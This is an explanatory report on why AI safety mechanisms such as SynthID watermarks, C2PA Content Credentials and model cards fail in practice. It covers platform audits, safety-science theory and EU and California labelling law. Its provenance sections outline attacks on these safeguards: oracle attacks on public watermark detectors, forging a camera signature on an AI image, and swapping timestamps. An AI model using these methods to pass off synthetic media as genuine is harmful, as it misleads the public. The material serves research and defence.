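# Organisational failures in AI safety mechanisms

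## How a safeguard that works in tests can fail in use

People who build, sell and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use many measures to limit its harm. Companies put invisible marks into generated images, publish documents on what a model cannot safely do, collect reports of incidents and restrict what a program may access. Any of these can pass its technical tests and then achieve nothing, because someone removed the mark, didn't read the document, filed the report without acting on it or chose the wrong setting. Researchers have studied such failures for decades in nuclear power, aviation, shipping and medicine, and most of the terms used to describe them come from those fields. Much of the writing about AI still argues by analogy from past disasters there.

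A simple example is a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, which spread quickly on Reddit and X in July 2026. McConnell had gone into hospital on June 14 and had hardly appeared in public since, which made the picture easy to believe. The file's origin was correctly marked with SynthID, a Google watermark. Image generators write this invisible mark into the picture itself, and software can detect it. The mark survived screenshots and re-sharing on both platforms, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Fact-checkers at Snopes found it on July 8, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, checked what appears to be the same picture in an X post of July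 7. OpenAI's public verification tool found the watermark there too, which points to OpenAI's own generator (the company had adopted SynthID in May).

TNW counts this as a win for the watermark, and it did help the fact-checkers. But an invisible watermark doesn't warn people scrolling past a post unless the platform detects it and labels the image, and none of the three reports mentions a label on the posts. The correction came after the image had gone viral.

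A *safety mechanism* is any tool, document, process or rule meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Its *technical efficacy* is how well it works under test conditions, when everyone uses it as intended. An *organisational failure* occurs when a mechanism could have worked but people, procedures, incentives or handovers prevented it. In the McConnell case, the watermark itself held up well. Whether the missing warning was an organisational failure depends on whether Reddit and X could have read the mark across all their traffic, which is unclear from the news reports.

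### The chain from signal to effect

Most safety mechanisms either carry information to someone who has to decide something or block an action. For an informational mechanism to have its effect, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone, or some program, produces the signal: a watermark, a test result, an alarm.
2. Someone passes it on.
3. The person or program that has to decide receives it.
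4. The receiver understands it.
5. The receiver acts on it.

After that, whoever runs the mechanism has to learn the result so that they can fix what did not work. A barrier such as a permission setting can involve fewer steps, because software enforces it without anyone having to read anything, but somebody still has to choose the setting and apply it everywhere it matters.

This chain breaks at different places for different fake images. The mark in the McConnell picture stayed intact but, as far as the reports show, ordinary viewers never received it in a form they could see. In June 2026, a fake picture showed a blue-haired person stuffing a California ballot box. *Image of a blue-haired person does not show 'California voter' committing fraud* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that it had both the SynthID watermark and, in the bottom right corner, a visible logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. People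 still posted it on X, Facebook and Threads as a photo of a real voter. They either overlooked the logo, did not know what it meant, or did not care.

After the Bondi Beach attack in Australia in December 2025, a fake image appeared to show one of the victims having stage blood applied. Gizmodo found a SynthID mark in the image using Gemini, which had become able to read such marks a month earlier. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* reports that Google's reverse image search also identified the image as AI-made. But many people had asked Grok and ChatGPT instead, which told them that the image was not AI-made, so they ended up worse informed than most people despite having done more checking.

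The chain can also be written as a formula. If $S_1$ to $S_5$ stand for the success of the five steps, the chance that the mechanism has its intended effect is

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2) \times P(S_4 \mid S_1, S_2, S_3) \times P(S_5 \mid S_1, S_2, S_3, S_4)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds in those cases where all the earlier steps have succeeded. Feedback stays outside the product, because it changes the factors for the next case and comes too late for this one.

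If each of the five factors is 90%, the safeguard works in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases and fails in the other 41%. A laboratory test of a watermark mostly measures the first factor, and raising that factor from 90% to 99% increases the overall success rate only to about 65%. If one neglected step works only 20% of the time, the overall rate cannot exceed 20%, however good the other steps are.

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whether or not the steps are independent. But multiplying success rates that were measured separately, over all cases, can give the wrong answer. If each of five steps works in 90% of all cases, multiplying gives 59%, which is right only if the steps fail independently, and they rarely do. The chain's actual success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same case, to 90%, if they always fail on the same cases.

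A safeguard that works in tests can fail in use partly because failures share causes. The psychologist James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) gives the example of a failing training department, which can show up as high workload, time pressure, ignorance of the system and poor motivation, each of which can lead to many different errors. Similarly, a short-staffed safety team is likely to rush both writing its own reports and reading other people's. People who mean to deceive can also avoid a safeguard. They can pick an image generator that adds no mark, so a success rate measured on ordinary holiday pictures is a poor guide to how well the safeguard works on pictures meant to deceive.

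Success at one step can also weaken the human check that follows it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. They argue that each satisfactory use makes the user a little less inclined to check, and that severe failures are too rare to correct the habit. This is plausible, and they cite experiments in which users accepted wrong AI recommendations, but their curve of this debt growing is an illustration that is not based on data. They describe the article as a perspective and say they do not estimate how common these failures are.

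When failures overlap, so that several components fail on the same cases, fewer cases are lost in a chain where every step has to succeed, but more are lost where any one of several safeguards would have been enough. Three independent filters that each miss 10% of hazards together let through one in a thousand, but if they all miss the same hazards, they let through one in ten. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common accuracy score for predictive models) objects to the first kind of calculation, in which organisations multiply a series of component failure probabilities, each assumed to be low and sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and then ignore the tiny result.

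Multiplying probabilities can also make success look too unlikely, as political scientists found. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's 1973 book *Implementation* describes how a federal programme in Oakland, California, fell short of its promises. A later essay, *The EDA in Oakland*, gives their diagnosis as "the complexity of joint action". The programme needed numerous approvals from a variety of participants, and somebody then had to maintain the agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied the chances of approval, and Alexander (2008) points out in *Improbable Implementation* that, on their numbers, it is a puzzle that any federal programme succeeds. Some do, and part of the explanation must be that people try again. If each of the five 90% steps gets a second, independent attempt, the chance of success rises to 99% for each step and 95% for the whole chain.

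The 59% figure illustrates the arithmetic and does not forecast how any particular safeguard will perform. But a second attempt requires someone to notice that the first one failed, and safety mechanisms are bad at revealing their failures. For example, nothing alerts anyone when a label fails to appear. Reason writes that managers get quick, clear feedback about production, while their feedback about safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive. He also cites some evidence that feedback matters. In a 1983 comparison of safe and unsafe companies, matched on other variables, an effective safety information system ranked second only to top management's concern with safety in distinguishing the two groups.

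The chain model also has a limit that better numbers will not fix. It is used to find a step that broke, but Kroll and colleagues argue that harm can come from parts that all work to specification. For example, American health providers used a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, with past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were, although its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Every step from producing a score to acting on it can work even when the score measures the wrong thing. Catching this takes an *end-to-end test*, which checks whether a safeguard has its intended effect at the last step and not only whether each part functions.

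### Latent conditions and imagined work

When a safeguard fails, the person closest to the failure usually gets the blame. Reason argued in 1990 that this is mostly a mistake. He distinguished active failures, which are errors and rule-breaking by front-line staff that do immediate damage, from latent failures, which are decisions that do no damage until local conditions trigger it. Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to make latent failures. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. That was an active failure. The latent failures included an overworked crew that was too small and strong pressure from management to keep the ship's docking schedule at Dover.

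Reason also cited an American nuclear industry body's analysis of 180 reports of significant events received in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes and classed 52% as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies, 7% as manufacturing deficiencies and the rest as external or unknown. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of the human performance problems, the largest share, while failure to follow procedures made up 16%. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the root causes. The figures cover only one industry forty years ago, and they depend on which events people thought worth reporting and what the analysts chose to call a root cause.

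Ten years later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) used the term latent *conditions* and observed that the decisions behind them may be mistaken but need not be. This matters for AI safeguards. Suppose a website's engineers decided to discard hidden data from uploaded photographs to save space. The decision was sensible until other companies began to store a picture's history in that data. According to Reason, latent conditions do harm in two ways. They make errors more likely where the work happens, through understaffing, fatigue or time pressure, and they leave lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms nobody trusts and procedures nobody can follow. The same article contains his well-known comparison of defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when holes in many slices momentarily line up.

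Kroll and colleagues list the Swiss cheese model among the older models that safety science has outgrown, because it assumes that failure is random. That seems harsh on Reason. In his account, chance affects when the holes line up, but the holes come from decisions, and one bad decision can open several. The criticism better fits the people who borrowed the model and took from it only that more layers are safer.

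Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on industrial and patient safety, looks at the same problem from the perspective of the people who write the rules. He distinguishes *work as imagined*, the assumptions people hold, stated or not, about how work should be done, from *work as done*, which is what actually happens, on one occasion or routinely. *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s. People who plan their own day notice at once when the plan goes wrong and adjust it, but those who plan for others, in another place and at another time, don't get this feedback. They also work from information that is incomplete, late and partly out of date.

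Technical tests of a safeguard usually assume idealised conditions. The testers know what the warning means, they have time to read it, and nobody upstream has altered the file. If they report high efficacy, the result is accurate for those conditions but may not hold in others. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 needed little further scrutiny because it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version had key differences that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. In AI, the most common idealised assumption may be about the human reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci describe review that exists in name only, where the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine.

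Hollnagel rejects the conclusion that everyone should simply do the work as written. He considers a perfect match between written and actual work unattainable, and wants managers to treat the gap as information about how the work is really done. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise compare the two without insisting that one is right. Reason adds evidence from organisations with unusually good safety records, including nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where people's timely adjustments are one of the main things keeping the system safe. Low *fidelity*, meaning that people use a measure differently from how its designers intended and tested it, can therefore be a symptom of failure or the only reason the measure works, and someone has to observe the work to find out which.

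### Whether technical and organisational causes can be separated

One objection to the idea of an organisational failure is that it can excuse bad design. People forget, hurry and misread in predictable ways, and a competent designer allows for that, so if a safeguard fails when a tired employee skips a step, perhaps the design was bad. Kroll and colleagues quote a safety engineer who wrote in 1915 that where an operator's act is essential to safety, the machine should make it mechanically necessary to perform that act before continuing. They also describe what happens when designers ignore this. In 2018 an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, and the car killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch for rare errors, a task people are known to do badly. Reason held that the remaining dangers in complex technology do not belong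 exclusively to either the machine or the human side, and he counted poor design among the latent failures.

How a failure is classified also depends on who investigates it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the accident model an investigator starts from shapes the procedure and therefore the findings. Accounts of Chernobyl, for example, disagree about what the operators did. Reason wrote in 2000 that they wrongly violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, which makes their actions active failures. Kroll and colleagues, relying on later historical work, write that the operators insisted they had followed procedure and that investigation found no deviation from it. In that account, the same actions were normal operation.

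The distinction between organisational and design failures is useful even though no clean line separates them, because a lawmaker or manager needs to know what to change more than whom to blame. They can largely work this out by asking whether the same mechanism would have worked if the organisation had acted differently, and whether a different design would have removed the need for the organisation to act. The answer to both questions can be yes for the same failure.

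| Would it have worked if the organisation had acted differently? | Would another design have removed the need? | Where the repair lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | In the organisation | A platform can read an invisible watermark but shows no label |
| No | Yes | In the design | A detector misses a screenshot of a marked image |
| Yes | Yes | In either, depending on cost and reliability | A ferry can sail with its bow doors open |
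| No | No | In some other mechanism | A fake comes from a freely downloadable model that adds no watermark |

The top row is open to doubt. A visible logo would mean viewers no longer depend on the platform, but people shared the ballot-box picture even though it had one. The screenshot case comes from a small trial by eWeek's reporter, in which OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the watermark survives screenshots. In the same trial, Gemini failed to recognise a ChatGPT image, although Google and OpenAI both use SynthID. The detector may have been too weak, or the two companies may not have given each other the means to read their marks, which would move the case up a row. The trial used too few images to show which explanation is right.

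Both questions are about things that did not happen, and Hollnagel is scathing about investigators who reason that "if only they had done X", the accident would not have occurred. After an accident, it is always possible to imagine a more careful employee. Collections of disasters don't help much either. Kroll and colleagues use cases to make a strong argument that many catastrophes followed rushed work, suppressed bad news and what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance (growing used to warning signs that have so far led to no visible harm). They did not set out to count how many organisations had the same habits and no catastrophe, so their paper cannot show how much such habits raise the risk.

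A better answer to Hollnagel is to find an organisation that did act differently with the same mechanism, which is sometimes possible. For example, IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reported an audit in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI images and videos, while labelling on many platforms still had significant gaps. Since three companies could read the mark, the others can hardly say that it was impossible to read. They may still have organisational reasons for not reading it, such as cost or priority.

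## Provenance data that is lost between the generator and the viewer

The OpenAI pictures that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled correctly carried *Content Credentials*, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the voluntary standard for these records. The record is stored as metadata in the image file, separate from the pixels. It can hold much more information than an invisible watermark but is much easier to lose.

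### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street and posts it on a social network. OpenAI's software attaches a cryptographically signed record, known as a manifest, stating that AI made the picture. According to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), later tampering with the record breaks the signature. A valid signature identifies who vouches for the record, but it does not prove that the picture is true, and the viewer still has to decide whether to trust that signer.

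The user then chooses what to upload. The original download still has its manifest, but a screenshot is a new file without one.

When an image is uploaded, the platform's software typically unpacks it into pixels, makes copies in several sizes and compresses each copy into a new file. The provenance manifest isn't part of the pixels, so it is lost unless someone has written code to carry it across. Copying it unchanged is not enough, because its signature covers the original file and will not match a resized one. The platform has to add a signed entry that records the resizing, or keep the original record elsewhere and link to it.

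A platform that reads the manifest before discarding it can still label the picture correctly, but nobody outside the company can then check the label against the manifest. The platform can also read the manifest and show users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told the publication Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

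Platforms were discarding metadata long before anyone signed it. A phone can store the coordinates of where it took a picture, so deleting them protects people who post from home. Metadata also makes files bigger, which adds up over billions of uploads, and older image-processing code often copies only the fields its programmers knew about. It is hard to tell how much each reason matters at any one company, but the privacy concern did shape the standard. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) notes that C2PA lets software leave location data outside the signature's protection so that people can remove it later. But none of the three reasons prevents a platform from reading the provenance record, saving the result in its own database and then deleting the record.

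Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define a measure for this kind of loss. They call it the durability of a signal, which in words is:

$$D = P(\text{readable on arrival} \mid \text{readable at the start})$$

Durability is a probability over the changes that a file is likely to undergo on its route, and it also depends on the checker's situation, such as which issuers they trust. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal survives 90% of journeys. The route matters most in this definition. A mark can survive every crop and compression in a laboratory's test set and still have a durability near zero, because the platforms people use delete it.

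### What happened to marked files on real platforms

Content Credentials seem to have almost never survived upload to major platforms in late 2025. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained a manifest with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

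One clip is weak evidence of how often platforms label AI videos. It is better evidence that they strip provenance data, because routine software does the stripping and probably treats other clips in the same format the same way. None of the companies explained the removal to The Washington Post on the record, though Google said that adoption would take time. Google, Meta, Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) and OpenAI all sit on the steering committee of C2PA. Not every missing label broke a promise, because Meta and Pinterest had committed to labelling only AI images, whereas TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would label AI video.

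Two audits by Indicator, which covers digital deception, measured how often platforms label AI content. For the first, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (October 2025), Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta made 516 posts containing AI images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress.

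Mantzarlis repeated the test for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). He made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of that improvement may come from a change in the test, since the October posts included videos from TikTok's in-app tool and the March posts did not.

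Both audits probably overstate how often platforms label content that is meant to deceive, since they covered only well-known generators whose owners had promised to mark their output, and deceivers can avoid those. The audits also did not measure whether viewers notice or understand the labels, and Indicator mentions ordinary users who struggle to interpret them.

### Why the labels went missing

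LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%, but as IPTC describes the results, their misses depended on which company's tool had generated the item. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Each platform would score exactly two thirds if the three companies' tools supplied equal shares of the test items.

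These gaps arise because one company's generator may write a metadata field that another company's platform does not read. Meta's generator attached no Content Credentials, although Meta helps steer the group that promotes them. It wrote Digital Source Type, an older field that IPTC maintains and that anyone can edit because it is unsigned. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise images marked this way. Instagram, which Meta owns, seems to read Digital Source Type and ignore Content Credentials.

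Pinterest was apparently the only platform that checked for both kinds of record, and it still missed Google's. Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software could handle only OpenAI's simpler records. IPTC inferred most of this from which images received labels, so it may be wrong about how a particular platform's software works. It also has a stake in its own metadata field. But its advice that generators write both kinds of record looks easy to follow and would have helped with Meta's images.

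Mismatched fields don't explain Instagram's whole result. Instagram labelled 15 of its 105 test images. If a third of the 105 came from Meta, its own parent company, then Instagram missed at least 20 of those 35, even though they were in a format that it reads. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also made a difference, which suggests that the phone app and the website handle files differently. Separate teams maintaining the two could easily create such a gap, and it would be hard to notice unless someone uploaded test files through both.

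Some provenance data is missing because the generator never added it. The Washington Post noted that the version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers in 2025 added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. A company's marking policy can therefore cover its consumer app but not the products that other businesses build on the same model.

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard immediately and only need to make it a priority. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, was more cautious, saying there may be real technical obstacles and asking companies to name them. LinkedIn's record supports Quinn's view. It showed no label on the Post's Sora clip in October 2025, but by March 2026 it was labelling all the OpenAI images and videos in the audit. The two tests differed, so the comparison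 is rough, but five months seems to have been enough for at least one large platform to improve its labelling.

Platforms also have a commercial reason to be slow to label AI-generated content. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports a comment by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that content is AI-generated. If so, platforms that earn money from engagement and label voluntarily are spending engineering time on something that may reduce their revenue. It is unknown whether this influenced any company's decisions.

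### Finding a lost record again

Because platforms routinely strip metadata, engineers have looked for ways to recover the record from the picture alone. One method uses an invisible watermark. The generator stores a copy of the manifest in an online database and hides an identification number in the pixels. If the metadata disappears, a checker extracts the number, looks up the manifest and verifies its signature. The other uses a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the picture's appearance, so that similar pictures get similar codes. The generator adds nothing to the picture, and the checker recomputes the code and searches a database for a close match. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes how C2PA combines such methods with the ordinary signed record under the name durable Content Credentials.

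Young and colleagues strongly prefer watermarks to fingerprints. They call a signed manifest that a checker recovers through a watermark a promising route to "high-confidence validation", where someone can verify claims about origin and edits with certainty under defined conditions. They say fingerprints cannot provide this and are costly to run at scale, so they recommend them mainly for manual investigation of high-risk cases. Fuzzy matching is a plausible reason for the lower confidence, because a fingerprint loose enough to survive cropping will sometimes match the wrong picture. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Andrew Jenks, who co-wrote the report, chairs it, so the team has a stake in the signed manifest. But they also describe ways to attack their preferred method, including altering a genuine photograph so that checking tools report it as AI-made.

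The European Union also uses layers. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet the EU's marking rules. Under the code, most content should carry at least two layers of machine-readable marking, because no single technique meets all the legal requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* identifies the layers as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

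A watermark makes it more likely that some signal survives the upload, but the platform still has to run a detector for each company's watermark, query the database that holds the manifest, check the signature and show the result. That is more work than reading metadata already in the file, and in March 2026 many platforms weren't doing even that reliably. If the watermark survives 95% of uploads and the platform looks up and labels half of the pictures that still carry it, about 48% of all pictures get a label. Raising survival to 99% would add two percentage points, while checking every surviving watermark would double the rate.

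Young and colleagues therefore make requests of platforms as well as generators. They want social media sites to use manifest validation as the default way to show provenance, and to let users download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools. They also say the databases need further research, including on whether to build one central collection or many separate ones. If every generator keeps its own, a platform has to arrange access to each.

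Watermark detectors were often missing or unreliable when the law began to require them. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported a study, conducted with the human rights organisation WITNESS, of thirteen companies whose generators had enough users to fall under California's law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one correctly identified all the test images from its own company's tool. In July, according to EBU Spotlight, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Cropping is a very common edit, so this failure is technical as well as organisational.

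Making detectors public also allows what security researchers call an oracle attack, in which an attacker with unlimited access to a detector alters a picture slightly, tests it and repeats until the tool no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues want additional safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before companies open their detectors to everyone. California and the EU required public means of detection from August 2026, whether or not companies had solved the problem.

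### Faults in the standard itself

The evidence so far mostly supports an organisational explanation, in which the record would have produced a label if companies had written, kept and read it consistently. The security analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues complicates this explanation. The group, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor, examined the C2PA specifications, several validators (programs that check Content Credentials) and the scheme that certifies products as conforming. They tried attacks and also used formal methods to analyse the protocols mathematically.

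C2PA makes two security claims. A validator should detect tampering with the record, and it should detect changes to the file, except in parts the signer has deliberately excluded. Golaszewski and colleagues add three goals they consider essential: everyone should agree on when the signing took place, different validators should give the same answer, and no part of the file should be open to undetected changes. They conclude that the standard and its implementations meet none of these five goals.

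A photographer, Adam Horshack, showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image as though the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made the signature worthless. Months later, a validator from Adobe still reported the signature as valid, another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. In another test, the researchers changed the location data in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. A conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning because the phone's signature did not cover that data.

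An attacker can also remove the timestamp and attach another, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A signed image from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This expiry problem matters for records that offices must by law keep for about two years.

These faults have a different effect from the losses measured in the audits, where labels went missing from honest uploads of correctly marked files. A perfect standard would not have restored those labels. Forgery is a secondary worry when a label marks a picture as AI-made, because deleting the record is easier than faking one. It becomes the main worry when Content Credentials are used to show that a photograph is real. A platform that displayed every record its validator accepted could give the forged Nikon image the same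 authority as a genuine photograph. To avoid this kind of confusion, Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate weaker ones, and that platforms look for ways to distinguish secure provenance from insecure. But such a filter would stop the Nikon forgery only if the validator detected that the certificate had been revoked.

Young and colleagues write that since version 2.3 of the standard, the certification scheme has defined and enforced security levels for the certificates that devices and programs use to sign records. Golaszewski and colleagues write that the scheme relies largely on companies' own reports and sets no security requirements for validators. Both can be right, because the first statement is about those who sign records and the second is about those who check them, including platforms that want to show labels.

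Some of the faults are organisational. Certifying products without examining what they do is a procedural decision that a group of companies can change. Others, such as the loose timestamp, are design errors. Pinterest's trouble with Google's records falls between the two, because Pinterest could have written better software, but a stricter standard would have left it less to write. Version 2.3 of C2PA, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers found that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They consider C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

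### Whom the law binds

Rules on marking AI content took effect in the European Union and California on 2 August 2026. Both sets of rules bind the companies that run generators, but they differ in how they treat platforms, where most of the records in these tests were lost.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. Providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as synthetic. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

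According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, but is "strongly encouraged" to preserve the marks and help people detect AI content. The guidelines also exempt private individuals who post deepfakes on social media in a purely personal capacity. So when someone shares a deepfake for fun, Article 50 binds only the company that made the generator.

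Providers must inform people no later than when they are first exposed to the content. For the marking duty, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when a person who wants to verify a picture opens the detection tool. Under this rule, people who scrolled past the fake of Mitch McConnell in hospital would have received no warning, because they did not try to verify it.

Platforms do have some obligations in the EU. A company such as Meta or Google is the provider of its own generators, wherever people post the results. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation, and the European Commission expects machine-readable marks to help them do so. A platform could meet that duty by labelling marked images, but it can choose other measures.

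California's law covers more of the chain from generator to viewer. The 2024 version applied to generators, and a 2025 amendment (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025) added platforms, sites that host models, and makers of cameras and phones. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data, show users whether it identifies a picture as AI-made, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

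| Who | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Company that provides a generator | Must mark outputs and make them detectable, from 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | Must embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool, from 2 August 2026, if it has over a million monthly users |
| Person or firm that uses the generator | Must disclose deepfakes, except in purely personal, non-professional use | No general duty to label |
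| Large online platform | No duty to keep or show other companies' marks | Must detect and show provenance data and not knowingly strip it, from 1 January 2027 |
| Site that offers models for download | No separate duty as a host | Must not knowingly offer a generator that adds no disclosure, from 1 January 2027 |
| Maker of cameras or phones | No duty | Must build in a hidden record of origin, on by default, for devices first produced from 2028 |

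California's legislators changed the platform duties again in September 2026, before the duties took effect. The earlier text covered data "embedded into or attached to" content. The new text (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) adds data "otherwise associated with" it, which seems to include a manifest that a platform must look up through a watermark. But platforms can ignore data that does not comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body, so a company's private watermark may well fall outside the duty. C2PA's records are probably covered, though Golaszewski and colleagues stress that C2PA is an industry effort and not a government or international standard, and a reluctant platform could try to argue that its records are exempt. The amendment also clarifies that platforms need not keep or display personal information, which removes the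 privacy objection to keeping the rest of the record.

The penalty may be too small to deter large platforms. A violator owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If courts count one violation a day, a platform that ignores the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is trivial for Meta or Google. If they count every unlabelled post, the sum could be enormous. Only public authorities can sue, because the law gives private citizens no right of action (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). They would need evidence of missing labels, which so far has come from journalists who uploaded a few hundred test files. Such tests also give lawmakers a baseline for judging a proposed rule. Washington State has adopted the same provenance requirements, effective 1 February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act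 as Federal Rules Lag*.

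## Model cards that are missing, incomplete or unread

A *model card* is a document stating an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. It is meant mainly for deployers, which often did not build the models they use. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, later adopted it as the standard introduction to a model. Cards can fail because the developer writes little or nothing, because the contents get lost when someone builds on the model, or because the deployer chooses a model without using the card.

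### What each part of a card is for

The 2019 proposal has nine parts, which Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) list in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. Each should help the deployer decide something. Suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency:

| Part of the card | What the hospital can decide with it |
|---|---|
| Model details, such as version and licence | Whether it may use the model, and whether the card describes the version it has |
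| Intended use, including uses to avoid | Whether to adopt the model for medical messages at all |
| Factors (groups and conditions that may affect performance) | Which patients' messages to test separately |
| Metrics and evaluation data | Whether the published tests resemble its own messages or it needs new ones |
| Training data | Whether privacy or copyright problems rule the model out |
| Quantitative analyses | How urgent a score must be before a nurse sees the message |
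| Ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations | Which safeguards to add |

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that included evaluation details. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), platforms had until then relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified images. Test results matter because a platform that doesn't know a classifier's error rates can only guess how many flagged images its moderators should check. Mitchell co-wrote the article, so its favourable view of the card is unsurprising, and it is too early to know whether the card has changed any platform's practice.

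### Cards that are missing or leave out the limits

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found model cards for 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. In October 2022, the share was 43%, or 32,111 cards for 74,970 models, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024).

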